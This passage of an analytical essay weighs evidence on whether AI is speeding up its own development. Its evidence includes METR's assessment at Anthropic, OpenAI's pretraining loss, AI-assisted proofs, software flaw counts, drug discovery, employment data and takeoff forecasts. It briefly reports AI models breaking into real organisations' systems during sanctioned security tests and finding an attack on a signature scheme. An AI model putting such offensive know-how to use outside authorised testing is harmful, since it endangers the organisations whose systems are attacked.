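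In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people in its research teams. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have been working on anyway, which excludes extras like the 800 fixes. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had shown that developers overestimate how much AI helps them.

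### The trial in which AI slowed people down

According to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent. Economics experts and machine learning experts both predicted savings of nearly 40 percent.

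The trial is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do for programmers, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which could do far less on their own than the models of 2026. In February 2026, METR published results from a second round. Developers from the first trial now took about 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. New recruits took about 4 percent less time, with a plausible range from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may not have changed either group's speed.

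The true gain by then was probably larger, because METR's sample left out some of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. A developer who relies on AI all day is unlikely to join a study that forbids it half the time. Developers had also begun to run several agents on different tasks at once, which made it unclear how long each task took. This was one of the changes that led METR to rethink the trial.

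The finding that developers' self-estimates are unreliable has held up better. Even though they had just done the work, the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by nearly forty percentage points. In May 2026 METR criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for relying on such estimates, and for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

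Even if the fourfold estimate were exactly right, Anthropic's models need not improve four times as fast. In Ho and Whitfill's calculation for OpenAI, compute had about two thirds of the weight in research and staff had about one third. With those rough weights, staff who each get four times as much done raise the total research effort by a factor of only about 1.6, the cube root of 4. Doubling the total effort would require each person to get eight times as much done.

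Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was even more sceptical. He expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration either, but they changed their minds after Anthropic let them see its internal data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

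METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the best evidence so far about the third measure. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, putting in about the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

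Using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The data included powerful models that Anthropic had not released. Without the latest of these, the estimate was about 1.7, so people who saw only the public models could reasonably have missed part of the acceleration.

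METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true speedup was 1.3x or 3x. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a checkable result.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which makes the finding more surprising. If growing compute supplied half of the earlier progress and still adds the same amount each year, everything else, such as better algorithms and data, must contribute three times as much as before for the yearly total to double. METR had thought a clear acceleration unlikely because good ideas get harder to find and so much of AI's progress depends on more compute.

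METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration in Anthropic's progress, perhaps 80 percent. If progress is twice as fast as before and the causes simply add up, it would still be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, so AI would be making it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The 80 percent is a judgement based on interviews, surveys and internal data, because there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

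Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and less through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that these would soon play a larger role. This seems to conflict somewhat with the claim that Claude led 26 percent of the research in August. Both may be true if Claude mostly leads smaller pieces of research within projects that people have chosen, but the percentage alone doesn't show this.

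The investigation's weakest number has received a lot of attention. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model thought it made them about twelve times as productive on average, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, where enthusiasts may be more likely to answer. It is also a self-estimate, with the problems that the 2025 trial exposed. With a one-third weight for staff, a twelvefold gain would speed up research about 2.3 times, which is compatible with METR's doubling. But an eightfold gain would be enough for a doubling, and the poll is far too crude to distinguish between the two gains.

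### What the public could not check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from METR's text. The full report was about 100 pages long, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been redacted and which conclusions depended on it. METR warned that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and its own team disagreed about parts of it. It also warned that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than it should.

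Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about. That is a reasonable argument for withholding methods but a less convincing one for withholding simple totals, and OpenAI published its own record of progress less than three weeks later.

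In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

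The difference matters because Anthropic has committed to an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against its safety policy. The company was then about to go public. The quiet period after the share sale, when securities law makes companies wary of releasing new figures, lasts until 14 December 2026.

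### Whether something else caused the doubling

When METR included models from all developers, it got a lower figure, with models improving only 1.4 times as fast as before. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Anthropic's figure could be higher because its earlier models were better than their scores, which would make its later progress look too fast. It could also be higher because Anthropic trains its models less than its rivals do to score well on such tests.

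The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration may come from a one-time change that reached OpenAI earlier. OpenAI's progress on the index became about twice as fast in 2024, when it began training models by trial and reward to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but its pace roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited AI agents with the 2024 acceleration, because the agents weren't good enough. And if Anthropic's doubling had come on top of OpenAI's, one might expect the leading edge of the field to have sped up twice, which it has not.

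This is a serious objection, and other evidence partly supports it. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures of AI's abilities and attributed it to reasoning models. METR itself lists an unusually slow start at Anthropic as one reason it might have overestimated the acceleration. But METR had access to staff and data that the blogger did not, and it still thought AI was the main cause by October 2026.

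The next year should help decide between the two explanations. If Anthropic was only catching up on a training method, its progress should continue at the new speed or slow down as the method runs out of easy gains. If AI's help is the main cause, progress should speed up further with each better model. METR saw hints that some growth rates had risen again recently. It also found no bottleneck in ideas, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. METR did not publish how much each extra point on the index now raises research productivity. An increase of about 15 percent per point would show that the loop can sustain itself.

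Well-specified tasks may also give too favourable a picture. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares predictions based on test scores with data that OpenAI and Google have released about AI's work inside those companies. On real research work, AI managed much shorter tasks than predicted. From June to October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete 80% of the time at OpenAI also grew much more slowly than forecast. These data concern different companies from METR's, so they don't contradict its estimate, but they suggest that a company's models can improve twice as fast on tests without becoming twice as useful to its researchers. METR noted, however, that Anthropic's index has sometimes understated how fast AI's real-world effects were growing.

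### OpenAI's pretraining record

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, presented the company's record of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI tests each model on part of the company's own code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions.

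A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent on average, using the geometric mean.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37 percent | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A model of 2026 | 0.76 | 47 percent | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

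The changes in the third column look small compared with those in the fourth. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed trends in pretraining loss, a measure of prediction error, for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

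The faster fall in loss doesn't show that OpenAI's models are getting better seven times as fast, because the loss measures only pretraining. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out. The models still became much more capable, mainly because OpenAI trained them to reason after pretraining. The loss therefore understates how fast models were improving before, which makes the recent speedup look larger than it is. The loss may also understate recent progress, because no model can predict code perfectly, and each further reduction probably represents a larger gain in ability as the loss approaches its unknown minimum.

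Measurement problems could also have affected the shape of the curve. After GPT-4, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and the test set is small. Ord suspects that the sharp bend is partly an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. Microsoft has since tested one of its own models on OpenAI's data and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. More results from companies that use the same data and tokens would make the measure much more useful.

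OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term research and spending on compute, and only a smaller part of it to automation. This is fairly believable, because a company that wanted to impress people with its AI researchers would have given automation more credit. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar account from public information. OpenAI had struggled for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and the bend in the curve falls at about that time. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the ideas that people had built up in the meantime, and then used computing power it already had.

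If so, OpenAI's sevenfold figure is much weaker evidence of a feedback loop than Anthropic's doubling, because a sudden fall after a long delay may not last once the backlog of ideas is used up. But OpenAI also says AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to its most recent models. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it recently did in mathematics.

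### Who is changing the algorithms

The remark about design contributions is relevant to the argument that AI must rewrite its own algorithms and architecture to transform society. At the leading companies, AI now helps change the algorithms that train the next models, and at OpenAI it has begun to help design those models. In most of this work, a model with fixed weights writes code or suggests an experiment, and the results go into a different model. People choose the aims, decide which ideas deserve a large training run and approve the outcome.

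According to McCandlish's summary, METR thought AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had said of systems that design their own successors, "We are not there yet." RAND researchers also knew of no disclosed system that designed its own successor. Secret systems might be more advanced, but METR saw more of Anthropic's secrets than any other outsider, and it still described people using AI as an assistant.

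Even METR's lower estimate of 1.3 is a problem for the original argument because, by METR's account, AI has already sped up AI development while people remained in charge, without any model having to redesign itself first.

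## What AI has changed outside the computer

Before language models existed, software that could not learn anything had already wrecked machinery and lost fortunes, and AI can affect the world in the same ways. This is evidence against the original argument's premise that software acts only in a virtual domain. A company could still double the speed of its AI research without affecting anyone outside the industry, which is roughly what that premise implies.

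### How output reaches the world

AI most often changes the world outside the computer through people who act on its output. For example, thousands of drivers following a navigation program's advice can fill a quiet street with traffic. The size of the effect depends on how many people trust the output and whether they have the money, skill and authority to act on it.

Networked machines carry out commands without anyone reading them first. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while showing the operators normal readings, and probably destroyed about a thousand of them. It followed instructions its programmers had written in advance and never redesigned itself. Pumps, power switches and bank accounts also accept commands over networks, so the main obstacle to controlling them is often getting access. During cybersecurity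 tests in 2026, AI models broke into the systems of real organisations.

In an automated laboratory, software specifies amounts, temperatures and times. Robots carry out the experiment, and instruments send back measurements that a model can use to choose the next experiment. Factory robots and delivery drones also turn software's output into movement, though each can do only the jobs its hardware allows.

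Markets can respond to software within minutes. In August 2012 a faulty trading program at the American firm Knight Capital bought and sold shares for about 45 minutes and lost roughly $440 million. A rival bought the firm the next year. Investors also react to AI that doesn't trade. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value on one day in January 2025, largely because the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model.

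The claim that software stays virtual is therefore false. It might still be true that fixed software can affect the world but never contributes anything important enough to transform it. AI's discoveries in 2026 are a better test of this weaker claim.

### Proofs that mathematicians had failed to find

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of a formula now called the Riemann zeta function (the inputs that make it equal zero) lie on one straight line, apart from a simple series of known exceptions. The zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

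Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote in a note that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

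Alpöge published 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, instead of an ordinary paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Volunteers had confirmed that the proof was of the exact statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Lean, and had checked it with several independent programs.

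An earlier attempt suggests that Alpöge's expertise may have mattered. Anthropic had reported that a staff member who was not a mathematician asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude did not prove it, but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. The comparison is loose because Claude may also have improved by November.

Three days after the Riemann proof, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The theorem has consequences for the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The theorem means that the permanent, unlike the determinant, can't be computed efficiently, because the number of additions and multiplications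 it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

An efficient short cut would need at most about n^k steps for a table with n rows, where k does not change as n grows. Anthropic's proof shows that the exponent must keep growing, at least in proportion to the cube root of log n, while OpenAI's slightly weaker bound uses the fourth root, according to the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. In its paper, Anthropic credits the discovery to "an internal research Claude model", as quoted in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

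In July, Alpöge and Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture by finding a counterexample with three variables. Roytburg (2026) reported the result at the time in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns rules that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones, using only addition and multiplication. It says that if such a rule stretches space by the same nonzero factor around every point, another rule of the same kind can undo it.

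These examples bear on the original argument because the models were probably fixed. This is easiest to establish for public models such as Fable 5, because ordinary users cannot alter their weights. Another example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which Aaronson reports supplied the main ideas for a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points. Computer scientists had looked for such a method for decades.

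Anthropic has not released the model behind the Riemann proof, so outsiders can't rule out that engineers trained it further during the work. But that would still have been people improving a model, which is not enough according to the original argument.

### Whether the discoveries add up

Famous proofs could be rare successes among many failures. In *How much has discovery accelerated?*, METR therefore looked for changes in the overall rate of discovery, using data up to August 2026. For one of its measures, it took five lists of open problems that mathematicians had drawn up years earlier and counted the problems that AI had helped solve. It found three in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture. METR considered this only weak evidence of acceleration, because so few of the listed problems are ever solved.

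METR also found that mathematicians posted 743 combinatorics papers on a large preprint server in July, up from 377 in January. But the number of papers measures activity better than discovery, because AI makes it easy to write papers that nobody needs.

The evidence became much stronger in the autumn. In September OpenAI solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The solution is a singularity, in which an infinitesimal part of a fluid begins to flow infinitely fast, according to Quanta Magazine. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis came within weeks after the mathematician Terence Tao suggested 2050 as a possible date for one, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

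OpenAI also released hundreds of results on one day in October. One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) writes that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She could not read OpenAI's paper without help from AI.

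A more recent result goes further than METR's optimisation series on the work needed to multiply very large tables of numbers. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI has proved that the lowest possible exponent for how this work grows with table size is exactly 2.25. The previous record was about 2.37. For large enough tables, doubling the number of rows and columns therefore multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. AI systems spend much of their time multiplying such tables, but methods of this kind often save time only on tables far larger than anyone uses.

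These proofs are major breakthroughs in mathematics, but most have so far changed little outside universities. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so engineers have little reason to do anything differently now that it is proved. James Maynard, a leading number theorist, called it "slightly unsatisfying" that AI had produced the proof, and noted that no human yet fully understands it.

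### Codes and software flaws

Mathematical results can affect the outside world much more directly through cryptography, because people base security decisions on which problems they think are hard. In July 2026 Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, which describes an attack that Mythos Preview found while working with one researcher. The attack was on HAWK, a digital signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

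The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Cryptographers measure that strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work needed to break a key. Cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64, for example, makes it about 18 billion billion times easier to break.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so no existing system became unsafe, but the US government lost one of the methods it was considering. A model's output had changed an important technical decision within a day, and only a few experts, who could check the work, needed to accept it.

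AI has since affected cryptography on a larger scale, though its influence is harder to isolate. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On the same day, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the government's most sensitive systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption. The steps include planning to replace hardware where necessary (MeriTalk, *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*).

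OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the U.S. government's call to upgrade encryption systems, according to the Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026). The experts consulted for Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to upgrade quickly. The NSA had planned the change for years because spies can store encrypted messages now and decrypt them once quantum computers are good enough. AI seems to have made this existing plan more urgent, whereas HAWK might well have become a standard if not for AI.

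METR found its clearest acceleration in the number of flaws disclosed by the makers of four widely used kinds of software. These include cURL, which transfers data over the internet; OpenSSL, which encrypts connections; and the web browser Firefox.

| Software | Flaws disclosed in all of 2025 | Flaws disclosed in 2026 | Share of the 2026 flaws linked to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42 percent |
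| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 46 percent |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11 percent |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3 percent |

The last column makes it hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused. Even excluding every cURL flaw linked to AI, 21 were found in less than six months, more than twice the total for 2025. Some people may have used AI without mentioning it. Others may have searched harder without AI because they feared what attackers could do with it, in which case AI caused part of the rise without finding the flaws.

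Harm can also grow more slowly than the number of flaws found. Of the 15 cURL flaws linked to AI, 12 were of low severity, a larger proportion than among the other cURL flaws. *How much has discovery accelerated?* also cites figures from the security company VulnCheck for the first half of 2026. The number of newly disclosed flaws was 45 percent higher than in the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used was only 10 percent higher. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so this gap could still close.

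### AI's part in building these models

The companies behind these discoveries already used AI to build AI, and code written by earlier versions of Claude presumably helped produce the latest ones. The discoveries therefore show that a model need not rewrite itself while it works, but they don't rule out a contribution from AI-assisted development. By Ord's broad definition of RSI, even the Riemann proof could count as one of its products.

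METR's estimates imply that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast with AI as it would have been without it. If that had been true for all thirteen months from October 2025 to the Riemann proof, the same progress would have taken about 22 months without AI, and the proof would have come around August 2027. This is a rough guess, and the actual delay would probably have been shorter, because AI helped less at the beginning of the period.

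This estimate assumes that people would have found the same improvements later without AI's help. If so, AI's help with its own development brought these discoveries forward by some months but was not necessary for them. Nobody can test that assumption directly, but it is at least plausible, because people had improved language models quickly for years before AI could write much useful code.

### From a prediction to a patient

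Medicine offers clearer examples because some of its AI tools predate AI that writes code well. Around 2019, Insilico Medicine began looking for a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills within a few years of diagnosis. Its software compared data from diseased and healthy tissue and identified a protein called TNIK as a likely cause of the scarring. Other models then proposed molecules that might block TNIK. Chemists made and tested about 80 of them, and by early 2021 the company had chosen the one now called rentosertib.

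Healthy volunteers first took the drug, rentosertib, in late 2021, and a trial in patients began in 2023. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025. The 71 patients, all in China, took rentosertib or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out on average about 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less.

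These results are encouraging but far from conclusive, since each group had fewer than 20 patients and the trial mainly tested safety. Finding the protein and the molecule took roughly a year and a half, and the later stages took more than four years. Even if the software had produced the molecule instantly, patients would have been closer to a treatment only by that first year and a half. Better predictions might eventually save time in trials too, by identifying drugs that would fail.

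Robots can speed up laboratory work. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described experiments in which GPT-5 looked for cheaper ways to make proteins without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and a program checked that the equipment could make them. Robots then prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced, and GPT-5 used the measurements to plan the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost of the protein was about 40 percent below the previous lowest.

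GPT-5 could learn from each round by reading the results, without any change to its weights. People still chose the goal, loaded the ingredients and looked after the machines. The task also suited automation unusually well, because each experiment was small, was quick and gave a numerical result, none of which is true of a lung drug trial.

The software in an automated laboratory can also misidentify the materials the lab makes. In 2023 the builders of the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, reported that its robots had made 41 new materials in 17 days. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop re-examined the data with colleagues and concluded that none of the materials was new. In their view, the software had often mistaken known compounds for new ones. The robots had mixed and heated the powders, but the value of that work depended on identifying the products correctly.

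When people rather than robots do the laboratory work, their skills can limit how much AI helps. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues describe a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group completed a core set of biology tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of the other group, and the difference was not significant.

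Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks, though chance could explain these differences too. Models have also improved a lot since then. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer what people can do in a laboratory from how well a model answers biology questions. Keeping cells alive takes practice, and a novice may not notice a mistake and so may not ask the model for help with it.

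### Jobs and output

The economy has many more such gaps between what AI produces and what people get from it. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports on a study by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

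If the two figures are comparable, 10 percent more coding activity led to only about 2.5 percent more releases. Some of the extra code may have improved existing programs without adding to the number of releases. But Narayanan would also expect this gap, because engineers who code faster still have the rest of their work to do. The download figure also suggests that users did not want many more programs.

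Academic research shows a similar pattern. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that the number of papers about AI had more than quadrupled in recent years, while output in other fields had accelerated only slightly. Brand also had AI agents look for errors in 4,800 mathematical proofs. The errors they found were, if anything, more common in 2025 than before, though they should have become rarer if many mathematicians had been using AI to check their proofs.

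In June 2026, Brand suspected that researchers had not yet adapted their habits and that their attention was limited, since they need to understand whatever AI does for them. This may already be changing, as METR's later figures showed about twice as many combinatorics papers per month as in January. But if researchers can't read the extra papers, science may not speed up as much as publishing does.

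AI's effect on employment is harder to identify. The workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who left their jobs found others in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

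The timing suggests that AI is responsible but doesn't prove it. Companies may have hired too many people during the pandemic, and more customers may be solving their problems on ordinary websites. Researchers need to compare similar workers with and without AI to isolate its effect.

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that introduced an AI assistant to its customer support staff in stages. The assistant, which used a version of GPT-3, suggested replies that the staff could accept or ignore. With its help they resolved about 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced workers gained the most. Because the staged introduction let the economists compare staff who had the assistant with staff who did not yet have it, this is good evidence that AI caused the improvement, and the model did not have to redesign itself to achieve it.

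If every call centre became 15 percent more productive and customers asked for no more help than before, employers would need about 13 percent fewer workers. Revelio measured a fall less than half as large. Many call centres may not use such tools yet, or may use them badly. Cheaper support may also lead companies to offer more of it. But a chatbot that handles a conversation alone saves more labour than a tool that assists a worker, so the fall could exceed 13 percent.

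National productivity statistics are an even less reliable guide to AI's effects. According to the first official estimate, American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2025, but it was only 1.9 percent higher than a year earlier, which matches the average annual growth from 1988 to 2022. Output per hour can also jump because demand rises faster than companies can hire, or because they lay off their least productive workers.

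AI could easily have a real effect on productivity that is too small to see in these statistics. If AI raises output per hour by 15 percent in jobs that account for 5 percent of the economy, national productivity rises by about 0.75 percent in total, or a quarter of a percentage point a year if the change takes three years. People in those jobs would notice, but nobody could pick out the gain from the quarterly figures. The effect would probably become visible in the statistics only after AI had spread to much more of the economy, so weak figures are compatible with both the slow change that Narayanan and Kapoor expect and the early stages of a much faster one.

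## How forecasts treat self-improvement

We can't yet tell from economic statistics how fast AI will change society, so we have to rely on forecasts. Some forecasters extrapolate from trends, some simulate the feedback loop of AI improving itself, and others survey experts or write scenarios. Much of their disagreement comes from how they treat self-improvement, which some ignore completely.

### Extending a trend

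Trend forecasters most often use METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. According to Chan and colleagues, this length doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete tasks that take an expert several months, which is long enough for many AI research projects. Chan and colleagues call such extrapolations tentative.

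The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, as Anthropic notes. Suppose AI starts from 16-hour tasks in mid-2026:

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Length of task in mid-2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 4,096 hours, or about two working years |
| 4 months | 6 | 1,024 hours, or about six working months |
| 7 months | 3.4 | About 170 hours, or one working month |

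This calculation doesn't explicitly include AI's help with AI research, but the help AI has already given made the recent trend steeper. Extending the line assumes that AI will keep adding about as much as before, which underestimates future progress if that help is growing. The line could also be too steep. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, pointed out in December 2025 that companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning since 2024, which they can't keep doing at the same pace once it takes up most of their training compute.

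Another trend is AI revenue. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from about $20 billion of annual revenue at the leading AI companies, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world's output, around the end of 2031. The project gives this extrapolation some weight, though it admits that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off.

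### Simulating the feedback loop

Simulations explicitly model AI's help with AI research. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, an early example, divides this research into many tasks. As AI takes over more of them, research speeds up and AI software becomes more efficient, which lets AI take over further tasks. With Davidson's original settings, the model's forecast for human-level AI was 2040. With newer data on compute and algorithms, which both improved faster than he expected, the forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s.

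The AI Futures Project's own model is more detailed and has three stages:

1. AI takes over coding. This stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff.
2. AI acquires research taste, the ability to choose directions, select experiments and learn from them. This stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human's taste and makes all human researchers obsolete.
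3. AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

The original version dates the first milestone by extending the trend in METR's time horizon and guessing what length of task an Automated Coder could manage. It then adjusts for slower growth in compute and staff, and for AI's help with research. It also allows each doubling of the time horizon to be easier than the last, because the project expects AI to eventually beat people at tasks of every length. The time horizon would then be infinite, which steady doubling could never achieve.

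This is plausible, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on one uncertain setting, how quickly the doublings get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing this setting could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 parameters instead of 33, so it is much easier to see which assumptions produce its answer, though it isn't necessarily more accurate.

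In the third stage, better coding helps less and less, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. The speed of research then depends mainly on research taste. The project combines three estimates: how much more the best researchers get from an experiment than average ones, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Together they give the ratio of the time each doubling of research speed takes to the time the previous doubling took.

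In the model behind the project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, this ratio was about 0.7. In the new model's median case it is 1.2, so each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months with the old ratio and 45 with the new one. The ratio was below 1 in 38 percent of the new simulations. The ratio counts only improvements in taste, so growth in compute would make the real process faster.

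By the project's own account, only some of the settings come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses. Running thousands of simulations shows what those guesses imply but can't make them more reliable.

### How a new model moved the date by up to five years

The project's April 2025 model, with median settings, gave January 2027 for a "superhuman coder", a milestone similar to the Automated Coder but somewhat more demanding. If the time horizon grew only exponentially, the date was September 2028. The December 2025 model gave December 2031. The project divides the larger gap, of about five years, as follows:

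| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years |
| Counting compute for experiments as well as labour | 1 year |
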